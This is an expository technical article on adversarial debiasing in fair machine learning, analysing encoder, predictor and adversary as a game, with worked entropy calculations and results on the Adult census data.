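# Adversarial Debiasing as a Game: What Label Access Changes and What Equilibrium Guarantees

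## The players, what each one sees, and what they are scored on

Adversarial debiasing is a method for training machine-learning models whose outputs depend as little as possible on a protected attribute, such as a person's sex or race. One neural network converts each person's record into a list of numbers. A second network, trained alongside it, predicts the protected attribute from those numbers, and training penalizes the first network whenever those predictions are good. Because one network is trained to raise a shared score and the other to lower it, researchers analyse the method as a game and ask what each side can achieve when the other plays as well as possible. The method is widely used. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026), a survey of bias in speech systems, covers a family of variants, and *FairITR* (Chen, Qian and Chen, 2026) applies the method to rules that choose a treatment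 for each individual.

The usual test case is to predict, from the US census records in the Adult dataset, whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The input X includes age, education, occupation, marital status and weekly hours. The task label Y is 1 for an income above $50,000 and 0 otherwise, and the protected attribute S is sex here. *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell, 2018) used 16,281 test records, in which 30.0% of the men and 10.9% of the women had Y = 1. These shares are the groups' base rates, and the gap between them causes most of the difficulty in the theory.

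The encoder turns X into the representation R. The predictor takes R and outputs a probability for each value of Y. The adversary also takes R, sometimes with other inputs, and outputs a probability for each value of S. Many papers call it the discriminator. Xie, Dai and colleagues set out this three-player game in *Controllable Invariance through Adversarial Feature Learning* (2017). The encoder and predictor train together against the adversary. A player "sees" a variable if that variable is one of its inputs.

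### Why deleting the protected attribute is not enough

Dropping S from the data would be much simpler, but it fails because other columns stand in for S. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call this redundant encoding. An obvious example is the family relationship column in the Adult data, which includes the values "Husband" and "Wife". Most cases are less obvious, but Edwards and Storkey (2015), in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, point out that any statistical dependence between S and the remaining variables lets information about S leak back into the decisions.

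Zhang and colleagues built a small artificial example. S is a fair coin flip, 0 or 1. A hidden quantity v equals S plus random noise, and u and w are separate noisy measurements of v. The label Y is 1 when w is positive. The model's inputs are S and u. Ordinary training gave a score of roughly 0.7u + 0.7S. Deleting S still leaves information about it in u, which is higher on average when S = 1. A cut-off halfway between the two group averages of u recovers S about 64% of the time. Adversarial training, with S still among the inputs, gave roughly 0.6u − 0.6S + 0.6. The negative weight cancels the part of u that comes from S, because u − S has the same distribution in both groups. So in this example, the adversarially trained model's score depends less on S when S is an input than when it is not.

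### Log loss and the best possible adversary

The adversary's score is its log loss. For each person, it outputs a probability for every value of S, and its loss is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the true value. A probability of 0.5 on the true value gives a loss of 1 bit, and a probability of 0.8 gives 0.32 bits. Confident mistakes give much larger losses. If S has two values and the adversary puts 0.8 on the wrong one, the true value gets 0.2 and the loss is 2.32 bits.

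Entropy measures uncertainty on the same scale:

H(S) = − Σ P(s) log₂ P(s).

The entropy of a two-valued S is 1 bit when the groups are equal in size and 0 when everyone belongs to the same group. Conditional entropy, H(S|V), is the uncertainty about S that remains for someone who knows another variable V. It equals the entropy of S among people who share a value of V, averaged over the values of V and weighted by how common each value is.

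Now let V be everything the adversary sees, and let q(s|v) be the probability it reports for s when it sees v. Its average loss splits in two:

E[−log₂ q(S|V)] = E[−log₂ P(S|V)] + E[log₂ (P(S|V) / q(S|V))]

= H(S|V) + (average divergence of q from P).

The divergence here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is never negative, by Jensen's inequality, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The adversary therefore minimizes its loss by reporting the true posterior, P(S|V), and that minimum is H(S|V). Xie and colleagues prove this for an adversary that sees only R, and Zhang and colleagues use the same identity for one that also sees Y.

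The result assumes an adversary that can represent any function of its inputs and has learned from unlimited data. A real network falls short of this, so by the identity its loss is above H(S|V). A high adversary loss during training can therefore mean either that R hides S well or that the adversary is weak.

With the scores in place the game fits on one line. The encoder and predictor minimise, and the adversary maximises,

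(predictor's log loss on Y) − γ × (adversary's log loss on S),

where γ is a positive weight that the designer picks. When the predictor and adversary are both the best possible for a given encoder, this becomes H(Y|R) − γ H(S|V), and only the encoder has anything left to choose. One extra bit of uncertainty about S is worth γ bits of uncertainty about the task. The task term has to be there: as Edwards and Storkey note, an encoder that only had to defeat the adversary could output the same constant for everyone.

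### Two kinds of independence

R and S are marginally independent when R says nothing about S on its own. In symbols P(S|R) = P(S), or equivalently H(S|R) = H(S). Any prediction that someone computes from R then comes out positive equally often in both groups. That property of a prediction is demographic parity:

P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 0),

where Ŷ is the predicted label.

R and S are conditionally independent given Y when R adds no information about S once Y is known, so that H(S|R,Y) = H(S|Y). The difference H(S|Y) − H(S|R,Y) is the conditional leakage. Hardt and colleagues introduced the corresponding condition for predictions, equalized odds, which requires Ŷ and S to be independent given Y. With yes-or-no labels, this means that both groups have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate. Equal opportunity is a weaker version that requires only equal true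 positive rates. In the income example, this means that men and women who earn above $50,000 must have the same chance of being classified correctly.

Anything computed from R alone also has both properties, which is the reason to work on the representation. The guarantee no longer holds if someone later combines R with S, for example by setting a different cut-off for each sex.

Researchers disagree about which property to want. Hardt and colleagues object that demographic parity permits a lender to choose carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, so long as the acceptance rates match, and that it rules out the perfect predictor whenever base rates differ. On the Adult test records, a model that got every income right would mark 30.0% of men and 10.9% of women as high earners, which violates demographic parity but satisfies equalized odds. The argument against equalized odds is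 that it treats the label Y as correct. If the label already reflects unequal treatment, a prediction that tracks it will too. Chen and colleagues, who study how treatments are allocated, want decisions to be independent of S, on the principle that access to opportunities should not depend on it.

### A worked population

A small invented population makes the quantities concrete. Half the people have S = 1. The label is Y = 1 for 80% of them and for 20% of the rest, and X reveals Y exactly, so an encoder can always copy the label into R if that pays. Out of 100 people:

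| | Y = 1 | Y = 0 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| S = 1 | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| S = 0 | 10 | 40 | 50 |

The groups are equal in size, so H(S) = 1 bit. An adversary with no information about a person does best by assigning each group a probability of 50%, and it predicts S correctly half the time.

Now reveal Y. Of the 50 people with Y = 1, 40 have S = 1, so the posterior is 0.8 against 0.2. Among those with Y = 0 it is the mirror image. The uncertainty is the same in both columns, and

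H(S|Y) = −0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2 = 0.258 + 0.464 = 0.722 bits.

The label alone therefore gives 0.278 bits of information about S. The best guess is S = 1 for everyone with Y = 1 and S = 0 for everyone else, which is right for 80 people in 100.

An adversary that has Y among its inputs thus reaches 80% accuracy before R contributes anything. No encoder can push it lower, since the adversary can ignore R. But if an adversary that sees only R reaches 80%, then R reveals as much about S as the label does. Residual accuracy is the share of people for whom the best possible adversary still guesses S correctly at equilibrium. Interpreting it always requires knowing how accurate the adversary would be without R.

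### Where the method came from

Adversarial debiasing descends directly from the generative adversarial network. In *Generative Adversarial Nets*, Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) trained a generator, which turns random noise into artificial data such as images, against a discriminator, which outputs the probability that a sample is real. At the ideal solution, the artificial data has the same distribution as the real data and the discriminator outputs 1/2 for every sample. The adversary in debiasing is a discriminator that predicts the value of S instead of whether a sample is real.

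Edwards and Storkey trace the idea further back, to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 1991 work on predictability minimization, in which a network learns features that a second network cannot predict from one another. Goodfellow and colleagues distinguish their method from Schmidhuber's because competition is their entire training criterion, whereas in his method it only regularises a network that has some other task. Debiasing is closer to Schmidhuber's method in this respect, since it always pairs the adversary with a task.

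Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015) applied an adversary to learned representations in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*. They wanted a classifier trained on one source of data, such as film reviews, to work on another, such as book reviews. To do this, they trained features to predict the label well while keeping a second classifier from identifying which source a review came from. Their gradient reversal layer passes the features forward unchanged but multiplies the training signal by a negative number on the way back, so a single pass improves the source classifier and makes the features less useful to it.

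Edwards and Storkey replaced the source with a protected attribute and aimed for demographic parity. They tested the method on the Adult data, with sex as S, and on hospital records, with race as S and readmission as the task.

Beutel, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Data Decisions and Theoretical Implications when Adversarially Learning Fair Representations*, noticed that the choice of records for the adversary changes the kind of fairness the model is trained towards. The target is demographic parity if the records include both labels. It is equal opportunity if they all have Y = 1, because the adversary's predictions of S are then conditioned on that label. Their experiments on the Adult dataset broadly agreed with this. Training the adversary on only high earners or only low earners did most to equalise treatment within the group it was trained on. In most of their runs, 500 records with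 a known S, about 1.5% of the training data, were enough for a marked effect. Using equal numbers of men and women in the adversary's data made the effect much stronger and steadier but reduced accuracy somewhat.

The papers of 2017 and 2018 changed what the players see. Xie and colleagues gave the encoder S as an extra input. Zhang and colleagues gave the adversary the true label to target equalized odds directly. On the Adult data, their model without an adversary wrongly marked 9.2% of lower-earning men and 2.5% of lower-earning women as high earners. With the adversary, those rates were 7.0% and 6.5%. The share of real high earners the model missed went from 36.7% to 43.5% for men and from 44.9% to 44.6% for women. Overall accuracy fell from 86.0% to 84.5%. The two groups' error rates ended up close, but a good part of the convergence came from wrongly marking more women as high earners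 and missing more high-earning men.

Zhang's adversary takes the finished prediction as input, so training against it protects only that prediction. In *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018) give the adversary R instead. They imagine a data owner who sells representations to firms without knowing their aims, and some of these firms may try to discriminate. An attacker is any model that such a buyer trains to predict S after the encoder is fixed, whereas the adversary takes part in the encoder's training. Madras and colleagues also score their adversary by its average absolute error within each group rather than by log loss, so the entropy formulas above do not apply directly to their objective.

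### Four information arrangements

Side information is anything a player sees besides its ordinary input. The two kinds that matter here are the label Y, which the adversary may see, and the protected attribute S, which the encoder may see. Including or withholding each one gives four versions of the game, and the general model of Madras and colleagues allows all four. *When Popularity Fails* (2026), a paper on recommender systems, uses the version in which the adversary sees Y but the encoder sees only X. In that paper, Y records an interaction between a user and an item.

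| | Encoder sees X | Encoder sees X and S |
|---|---|---|
| **Adversary sees R** (label-blind game) | Edwards and Storkey | Xie and colleagues; Chen and colleagues |
| **Adversary sees R and Y** (label-aware game) | *When Popularity Fails* | Zhang and colleagues on the Adult data, with the prediction in place of R |

Giving the adversary side information changes the encoder's target. In the label-blind game, the encoder's reward for hiding S is γ H(S|R), which is largest when R and S are independent. In the label-aware game, the reward is γ H(S|R,Y), which is largest when R and S are independent given Y. Giving the encoder side information doesn't change its target but widens the set of representations it can produce, as with the cancelling weight in Zhang's artificial example.

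The data requirements also differ. The adversary is used only during training, so a label-aware game needs Y only for the training records, where the predictor needs it anyway. An encoder that takes S as an input needs S for every new person the system handles, and Beutel and colleagues started from the observation that S is unavailable in many applications, including recommender systems.

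## The game when the adversary sees only the representation

In the label-blind game, R is the adversary's only input. When the adversary and the predictor both report the true posteriors, the game reduces to a problem for the encoder alone, as Xie and colleagues show:

minimise H(Y|R) − γ H(S|R).

The population fixes H(Y) and H(S), so the problem is equivalent to maximising I(R;Y) − γ I(R;S). Here I(R;S) = H(S) − H(S|R) is the mutual information, the number of bits that R reveals about S, and I(R;Y) is the same quantity for the task. Each bit about S lowers the objective by as much as γ bits about Y raise it.

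Xie's encoder also sees S, but the reduction holds without it. The encoder below sees only X.

### When hiding the attribute is free

Xie and colleagues distinguish two kinds of equilibrium. In the "win-win" kind, S is unrelated to the task, so both terms can reach their best values together for any γ. Their example is face recognition, where Y is the person and S is the lighting direction. In the "competing" kind, which includes most fairness problems, S and Y are related, and γ sets the tradeoff between the two terms.

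Their condition for the win-win case is that S and Y are independent, which is not quite enough. Suppose a camera photographs two people equally often, the light is on half the time independently of who is photographed, and every photograph without light comes out black. Here S is the lighting and Y is the person. An encoder that passes everything on leaves 0.5 bits of uncertainty about the person on average, because lit photographs leave none and black ones leave a full bit. To hide the lighting, the encoder can output the person's name for each lit photograph and pick one of the two names at random for each black one. R is then independent of S, but the predictor can no longer tell the real names from the random ones. Each name is right three times in four, so the uncertainty rises to 0.81 bits and the two terms still compete. The conflict disappears if X also determines Y, because R =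 Y is then perfect for the task and independent of S.

Real photographs of faces come close to that condition. Xie's experiment used the Extended Yale B dataset, with 38 people under five lighting directions, 190 training images and γ = 2. From the raw images, a classifier identified the person 78% of the time and the lighting 96% of the time. From the learned representation, the figures were 89% and 57%. Removing the nuisance helped the task, as the theory allows, but lighting accuracy remained well above the 20% expected from random guessing. The trained model was therefore far from an equilibrium that should have required almost no loss of task accuracy. The adversary also helped with machine translation into English, where S was the source language, French or German. It raised the BLEU score, which measures overlap with reference translations, from 35.3 to 36.1 for French and from 27.6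 to 28.1 for German.

### The worked population

In the worked population, S and Y are related: Y = 1 for 80% of one group and 20% of the other. X reveals Y exactly. Assume also that X carries no information about S beyond what Y carries, so that an encoder can only decide how much of the label to pass on. Three possible encoders are:

| Encoder | Uncertainty about Y (bits) | Uncertainty about S (bits) | Objective | Task accuracy | Adversary's accuracy |
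|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies Y | 0 | 0.722 | −0.722γ | 100% | 80% |
| Copies Y for a random half of people, sends a blank for the rest | 0.5 | 0.861 | 0.5 − 0.861γ | 75% | 65% |
| Sends the same constant for everyone | 1 | 1 | 1 − γ | 50% | 50% |

Copying beats the constant when −0.722γ < 1 − γ, which means

γ < 1 / (1 − 0.722) ≈ 3.6.

Below that weight, the encoder keeps the whole label and the adversary is right 80% of the time. Above it, the encoder discards everything, and the predictor and adversary are each right only 50% of the time.

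It may seem that some noisier encoder should win in between, but none does. Let q be the probability that Y = 1 given a particular value of R. The probability that S = 1 is then 0.2 + 0.6q, and that value of R contributes

f(q) = h(q) − γ h(0.2 + 0.6q)

to the objective, where h(p) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p. The encoder chooses how to spread people over values of q, subject to an average of 0.5. The function f is symmetric around q = 0.5. For γ below 1/0.36, or about 2.8, it curves downward everywhere, so it is lowest at the two ends, q = 0 and q = 1. For larger γ it curves upward in a band around the middle and downward outside that band, so its lowest point is either the exact middle or the two ends. The ends correspond to copying the label and the middle to sending a constant. Comparing the two gives the threshold of 3.6.

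So an equilibrium at a finite weight does not imply independence. At γ = 3 in this population, no player can do better by changing only its own strategy, yet the adversary still identifies the group four times in five.

The threshold also depends on the population. It is about 34 if Y = 1 for 60% of one group and 40% of the other, and 1.4 if the shares are 95% and 5%. The required weight is largest when the groups differ least, because the label then carries so little information about S that the encoder gains almost nothing by discarding the label. With two equal groups, the threshold is never below 1, since the label cannot carry more than one bit of information about a two-valued S. Xie and colleagues used γ = 1 in their fairness experiments. Their encoder also saw S and their data were richer, so this calculation does not apply directly, but it is a reason not to assume that a weight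 of 1 enforces independence.

Those experiments look better than the calculation would suggest. On the Adult data, with age as S, a logistic regression trained on R predicted age group about as well as always guessing the larger group, while income accuracy was 84.4%. Xie and colleagues also found that accuracy rose from 74.8% to 78.8% for people in whichever age group is rarer among those with their income label, so the model did rely less on the stereotype. It is harder to say whether R was independent of age, since a logistic regression can detect only fairly simple traces of it.

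At γ = 3.6, all three encoders in the table tie, as does any other encoder that copies the label for some share of people and sends a recognizable blank for the rest. These mixtures form a straight line between the two extremes, along which R reveals 0.278 bits about S for each bit it reveals about Y. For example, a designer can cap the leakage at 0.1 bits by copying the label for 36% of people. No choice of γ will single out that encoder, because any other weight makes one of the two extremes optimal.

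In the worked population, making R fully independent of S leaves R useless for any task. *Information-Theoretic Fairness with A Bounded Statistical Parity Constraint* (Zamani, Changizi and colleagues, 2025) gives the general reason. The probabilities P(S|X) form a matrix with one column for each value of X. If the encoder sees only X and this matrix is invertible, the distribution of X given R can be computed from the distribution of S given R. When R is independent of S, the distribution of X given R is therefore the same as the overall distribution of X, so R is independent of X too. In the worked population the matrix has columns (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8), and it is invertible because its determinant is 0.6. An invertible matrix must be square, so S needs as many values as X. When S has two values and X has more, the matrix cannot be invertible, and an encoder may be able to keep some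 useful information while making R independent of S.

Zamani and colleagues also show that if R reveals at most ε bits about S, it reveals at most H(Y|S) + ε bits about Y. For the worked population with ε = 0.1, this bound is 0.82 bits, while an encoder that sees only X gets 0.36. The bound is loose here because it covers encoders that also see S and Y.

### Unequal base rates put a floor under the errors

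The calculation above is for one small population. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove a limit that holds for every encoder and predictor. If a prediction Ŷ satisfies demographic parity, the error rates of the two groups add up to at least the gap between their base rates.

The proof takes three steps. Write b₁ and b₀ for the base rates and e₁ and e₀ for the error rates. First, within a group, the share of positive predictions can differ from the share of positive labels only if some predictions are wrong, so

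|bₛ − P(Ŷ = 1 | S = s)| ≤ eₛ.

Second, demographic parity means that both groups have the same share of positive predictions, p. Third, the distance from b₁ to b₀ is no longer than a detour through p:

|b₁ − b₀| ≤ |b₁ − p| + |p − b₀| ≤ e₁ + e₀.

If R and S are marginally independent, anything computed from R satisfies demographic parity, so the floor applies to every predictor built on R. At least one of the two groups must have an error rate of at least half the gap.

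The gap in the worked population is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The groups are equal in size, so the overall error rate is the average of the two groups' error rates and is at least 0.3. Accuracy under marginal independence therefore cannot exceed 70%. The constant encoder reaches only 50%, because predicting Y = 1 for everyone is wrong for 20% of one group and 80% of the other. An encoder that also sees S can reach 70%.

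The floor counts both groups' error rates equally, while overall accuracy weights them by group size. If one group is small, a model can place most of the unavoidable error there and still have a low overall error rate. In Zhao and Gordon's version of the Adult data, men are 67.3% of the records, and the base rates are 31.0% for men and 11.3% for women. If all 19.7 points of unavoidable error fell on women, the overall error rate would be 6.4%. Ordinary classifiers get about 16% of this dataset wrong, so the theorem by itself does not force a fair model to be less accurate than they are.

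#### Approximate independence

Training rarely produces exact independence, and Zhao and Gordon extend the result to cover that. The simplest version subtracts the remaining difference between the groups' shares of positive predictions:

e₁ + e₀ ≥ |b₁ − b₀| − |P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 1) − P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 0)|.

A second version applies to the representation itself. It subtracts the total variation distance between the two groups' distributions of R, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. Processing R further cannot increase this distance, so it limits how much the distribution of any prediction made from R can differ between the groups.

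When the groups are equal in size, total variation has a direct meaning for the adversary: the best possible guess of S from R is right with probability 1/2 plus half the distance. In the worked population, Zhao and Gordon's bound then becomes

task accuracy ≤ adversary's accuracy + 20 points.

Once the adversary's accuracy is below 80%, each further one-point drop lowers the ceiling on task accuracy by a point. Task accuracy falls faster for an encoder that sees only X. For any such encoder, the distributions of R for the two groups differ by exactly 0.6 times as much as those for the two labels, so lowering the adversary's accuracy by 30 points lowers task accuracy by 50 points. When the adversary's accuracy is 65%, the ceiling on task accuracy is 85%, but an encoder that sees only X reaches 75%.

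A third version uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which equals I(R;S) when the groups are equal in size and so measures leakage in the units of the adversary's log loss. This version is much weaker. For the worked population with no leakage, its lower bound on the sum of the error rates is 0.14, compared with 0.6 from total variation.

#### The floor and the Adult experiments

Zhao and Gordon trained a network with three hidden layers on the Adult data, with sex as S, and attached an adversary with one hidden layer of 50 units to the network's last hidden layer. They varied only the adversary's weight. The last column below gives their bound for approximate parity, applied to each run. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

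| Weight γ | Overall error | Sum of group errors | Parity gap | Floor on the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 15.7 | 27.5 | 18.9 | 0.8 |
| 0.1 | 15.9 | 27.8 | 19.0 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 16.2 | 28.6 | 11.3 | 8.4 |
| 5 | 16.6 | 29.5 | 3.2 | 16.5 |
| 50 | 20.1 | 36.0 | 2.8 | 16.9 |

Errors rise as the parity gap closes, as the theory predicts. But the sum of errors is well above the floor in every row, so the experiment doesn't test how tight the bound is. Most of the improvement in parity added little error. Going from no adversary to γ = 5 narrowed the gap from 18.9 points to 3.2 and added 0.9 points of overall error. Raising the weight to 50 added another 3.5 points of error and barely improved parity. The floor rose by only 0.4 points over that last step, so base rates don't explain the added error. A weight that large may have made the network hard to train, or it may have removed information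 about S that had little effect on the predictions.

Zhao and Gordon prove that the difference between the two groups' error rates is at most the sum of the noise in the labels, the distance between the groups' distributions, and the disagreement between the best decision rules for each group. Making the distributions alike removes the distance term, which they hoped would bring a compensating benefit by narrowing the difference in error rates. In the experiment, that difference fell only from 11.5 points without an adversary to 11.2 at γ = 50, which suggests that the other two terms dominate on this dataset.

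### Solving for the whole trade-off curve

A floor rules out some outcomes but doesn't show what an encoder can achieve. When the players are restricted in certain ways, the optimum can be calculated exactly. *On the Global Optima of Kernelized Adversarial Representation Learning* (Sadeghi, Yu and Boddeti, 2019) does this for a linear encoder, predictor and adversary, with the last two scored by squared error instead of log loss.

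Even this version is awkward as an optimisation problem. The objective is neither convex nor differentiable, because what matters is the set of directions in the input that the encoder keeps, and that set can jump from a line to a plane. The solution gets around this with linear algebra. First rescale X so that its components are uncorrelated and have variance 1. Then form the matrix

B = γ C_XS C_XSᵀ − C_XY C_XYᵀ,

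where C_XS and C_XY hold the covariances of the input with S and with Y. (The paper uses weights λ and 1 − λ, which amounts to γ = λ / (1 − λ).) The first term measures how much a direction in the input helps the adversary, and the second how much it helps the predictor. An eigenvector of B with a negative eigenvalue is a direction that helps the task more than it hurts, after weighting. The best encoder keeps exactly those directions and drops the others. Their number is the ideal size of the representation, which designers of neural networks normally have to guess.

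In the worked population, the input has a single direction, whose correlation with S is 0.6. B is then one number, 0.09γ − 0.25, which is negative when γ is below about 2.8. So the linear game has the same all-or-nothing solution as the game with log loss, but with a threshold of about 2.8 instead of 3.6. With many input directions, the encoder can drop them one by one as γ rises. On the CIFAR-100 image dataset, where Y was one of 20 broad categories and S one of 100 narrow ones, the ideal representation shrank from 19 dimensions at low γ to one at high γ.

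Sadeghi and colleagues extend the method to nonlinear encoders with kernels, which apply the same algebra to a large set of nonlinear features of X. They also give formulas for the two ends of the curve, so a designer can calculate from the data how much hiding S completely from a linear adversary would reduce task performance. They note that a cap on leakage may not correspond to any value of the weight, as happens along the straight line in the worked population. In their experiments, though, sweeping the weight appeared to reach every level of adversary loss on the training data.

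An exact solution can remove information that a neural network leaves in the representation. On the Yale faces, the kernel encoder reduced the accuracy of guessing the lighting to 20%, which is chance, and kept 86% accuracy on identity. With Xie's neural network, lighting could still be guessed with 57% accuracy, and identity accuracy was 89%, only three points higher.

The Adult result is harder to interpret. The linear encoder reduced each record to one number, from which a classifier predicted income with 84.1% accuracy, against 85.0% from the raw data. A neural network trained to predict sex from that number was right 67.4% of the time, the same as always guessing "man". But an attacker who knew everyone's true income label would do no better. By Zhao and Gordon's figures, men are about 85% of the high earners and 62% of everyone else, so the best guess is "man" either way. An attacker's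 accuracy can therefore equal the majority share even when the representation reveals the whole label.

#### What a linear adversary misses

The exact solution depends on the adversary being linear, and a linear adversary can miss a lot of information about S. Squared error has a related weakness even when the adversary is nonlinear. *On Characterizing the Trade-off in Invariant Representation Learning* (Sadeghi, Dehdashtian and Boddeti, 2021) shows this with a constructed example in which part of the input is the cosine of a hidden angle and part of S is the sine of the same angle. The cosine determines the size of the sine but not its sign, and both signs are equally likely, so the guess with the lowest squared error is always zero. The cosine therefore doesn't help the adversary, and the encoder has no incentive to remove it, even though it reveals a lot about S. In the paper's experiment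 on these data, adversarial methods covered only a small part of the trade-off curve and did not reach independence at any weight. The problem does not arise when the adversary is unrestricted and S has two values, because the average of S given R then determines the whole posterior.

Their remedy replaces the adversary with a measure of dependence, the sum of the squared covariances between each component of R and a rich family of functions of S. The optimum again comes from an eigenvalue calculation, and the method traces nearly the full curve. The measure detects every kind of dependence only if low-dimensional projections of the data are roughly normally distributed. They compared the method with adversarial training on US census records, with employment as Y and age as S, and on photographs of celebrities. It gave better trade-offs than the neural adversaries on every dataset. On the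 New York census data it still missed part of the curve, possibly because a weighted sum of two goals cannot reach every optimal compromise.

A compromise is to keep a deep network as the encoder and solve exactly only for the predictor and the adversary. Sadeghi, Wang and Boddeti (2021), in *Adversarial Representation Learning With Closed-Form Solvers*, use kernel regression for both, so each training step computes exact best responses to the encoder. They prove that an encoder optimised against approximate responses cannot beat the exact solution on both goals at once, because it would then have a better weighted objective than the optimum. However, training still optimises the encoder only locally.

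#### Work from 2026

*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) addresses a case that the closed-form solutions do not cover. Earlier kernel methods try to erase an attribute S by mapping the data to nonlinear features and removing the linear traces of S there. An attacker who applies another nonlinear function to the result may still recover S. Protecting against this attacker requires nesting one kernel inside another, and the resulting problem has no closed-form solution.

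Their method, Obliviator, works in rounds. In each round, an encoder reduces a kernel measure of dependence between R and S while preserving R's dependence on Y and on the original input. An eigenvalue step then rearranges the representation so that the task-relevant information is easier to find in the next round. Because the procedure is gradual, it shows how much task performance is lost as S is removed. Akbari and colleagues applied it to the internal representations of language models, including for predicting people's professions from biographies while hiding their gender. It kept more task accuracy than earlier methods at every level of erasure. Erasure reduced accuracy less in more capable language models, whose representations better separate task information from S. However, these trade-off curves are empirical and don't prove that no better encoder exists.

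For predictions, as opposed to representations, the best possible curve is known. Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, estimate it for classifiers that see both X and S. The optimal classifier predicts Y = 1 when the probability of Y = 1 exceeds a cut-off, and fairness only moves the cut-off. For demographic parity it becomes

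1/2 + λ / (2 P(S = 1)) for the group with S = 1, and

1/2 − λ / (2 P(S = 0)) for the other group,

where λ is the weight on the parity gap. The estimate needs only each person's group and probability of Y = 1, with no input features and no further training.

In their setting, every point on the curve corresponds to some value of λ, and there is no jump like the one at γ = 3.6. They assume that people's probabilities are spread smoothly between 0 and 1, so a small increase in λ changes the decision only for the few people near a cut-off. In the worked population, everyone's probability is exactly 0 or 1, and no one is near a cut-off until the weight is large enough to change the decision for a whole group of people at once. Since an encoder limited to X has fewer options than a classifier that sees X and S, its predictor's errors cannot fall below this curve. On the Adult data, with probabilities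 estimated by logistic regression, Sharma and colleagues' curve lay below the curves of all the fair-training methods they compared.

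## The game when the adversary also sees the true label

In the label-aware game, the adversary receives Y as a second input, so the encoder is no longer penalized for what the label itself reveals about S, as it is in the label-blind game. The adversary is at least as strong as before, because it can ignore the extra input, but the encoder can usually keep more of the information the predictor needs.

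Without R, a label-blind adversary can report the overall group shares, for a loss of H(S), while a label-aware adversary can report the group shares among people with the same label, for a loss of H(S|Y). The encoder cannot change this reduction in loss, so the reduction does not affect its choice. In the worked population, the loss without R falls from 1 bit to 0.722 bits. On the Adult test records it falls only from 0.918 bits to 0.882 bits, because income is less informative about sex there.

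Chi, Tian and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding and Mitigating Accuracy Disparity in Regression*, split the best label-aware adversary's loss into a fixed part and a part that the encoder controls:

H(S|R,Y) = H(S|Y) − I(R;S|Y).

The last term is the conditional leakage. They describe the game as a contest between Alice, who encodes, and Bob, who guesses each person's group with the labels in hand. Alice "cannot hope to fully fool Bob", and her best strategy is to tell him nothing about the group that the labels don't already reveal. With the predictor included, the encoder minimises

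H(Y|R) + γ I(R;S|Y),

plus a constant.

This demand is weaker in some respects but stricter in others. Under marginal independence, an encoder with access to S can reach 70% accuracy in the worked population by accepting half of each group. It then rejects 15 of the 40 people with S = 1 and Y = 1, and accepts 15 of the 40 people with S = 0 and Y = 0. A label-blind adversary can infer nothing about S from these decisions, but a label-aware adversary can infer that any rejected person with Y = 1 has S = 1. The conditional leakage is 0.118 bits, so the label-aware game penalises this solution even though the label-blind game does not.

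### Zhang's two propositions

Zhang and colleagues turn the two benchmarks into guarantees about the finished prediction Ŷ, which is what their adversary sees. The same reasoning works for R. Proposition 2 covers the label-blind adversary and assumes that

- S takes discrete values;
- the adversary sees only Ŷ;
- the adversary reaches the lowest log loss that anyone could reach from Ŷ;
- the predictor fools it completely, so that this lowest loss is H(S).

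Under these assumptions, Ŷ satisfies demographic parity. The lowest loss the adversary can achieve from Ŷ is H(S|Ŷ). If Ŷ and S were dependent, knowing Ŷ would reduce the average uncertainty about S, so H(S|Ŷ) would be strictly below H(S). The adversary could then achieve a loss below H(S), which the last assumption rules out.

In Proposition 3, the adversary also sees Y, and the benchmark becomes H(S|Y). Its lowest possible loss is now H(S|Ŷ,Y). If Ŷ and S were dependent given Y, this loss would be strictly below H(S|Y), and the adversary could again do better than the assumption allows. So Ŷ and S are independent given Y, which is the definition of equalized odds.

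The propositions' guarantees depend mainly on the assumption that the predictor fools the adversary completely, and the propositions leave open whether the game ends that way. In the label-blind game on the worked population with γ = 3, it doesn't. The adversary's loss at equilibrium is 0.722 bits instead of 1, so Proposition 2 does not apply. Zhang's Proposition 1 does address where training ends up, but under convexity assumptions that Zhang and colleagues concede most neural networks violate.

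Chi and colleagues and *When Popularity Fails* present conditional independence as the equilibrium, but their proofs optimise only the adversary's term. When the encoder is also trained on the task, some leakage may remain at equilibrium if it improves predictions of Y.

Zhang and colleagues add that the argument also holds for a weaker adversary, but with a weaker conclusion. If the adversary is limited to linear regression on Ŷ and Y, the argument guarantees only that Ŷ has no linear relationship with S once Y is known.

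### Copying the label in the worked population

In the worked population, the encoder has no reason to accept any leakage. The uncertainty about Y cannot fall below 0, and the label-aware adversary's loss cannot rise above 0.722 bits. An encoder that sets R = Y reaches both limits together, so it is optimal for every γ. Here are the three encoders from the label-blind analysis again, with lower scores better for the encoder:

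| Encoder | Label-blind objective | Label-aware objective |
|---|---|---|
| Copies Y | −0.722γ | −0.722γ |
| Copies Y for a random half of people, sends a blank for the rest | 0.5 − 0.861γ | 0.5 − 0.722γ |
| Sends the same constant for everyone | 1 − γ | 1 − 0.722γ |

In the label-blind column, the constant representation scores better than copying the label once γ exceeds 3.6. In the label-aware column, copying scores one bit better than the constant at every γ. Copying gives 100% task accuracy, whereas any representation that is marginally independent of S can reach at most 70%. The conditions of Proposition 3, including the one about fooling the adversary, also hold here at every γ, although an adversary that has the label still guesses the group correctly 80% of the time.

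The result requires only that X determines Y, whatever else X contains. Suppose X also included a column with the values "Husband" and "Wife". Passing on all of X would still predict Y perfectly but would leak information about S, so any positive weight makes the encoder drop that column.

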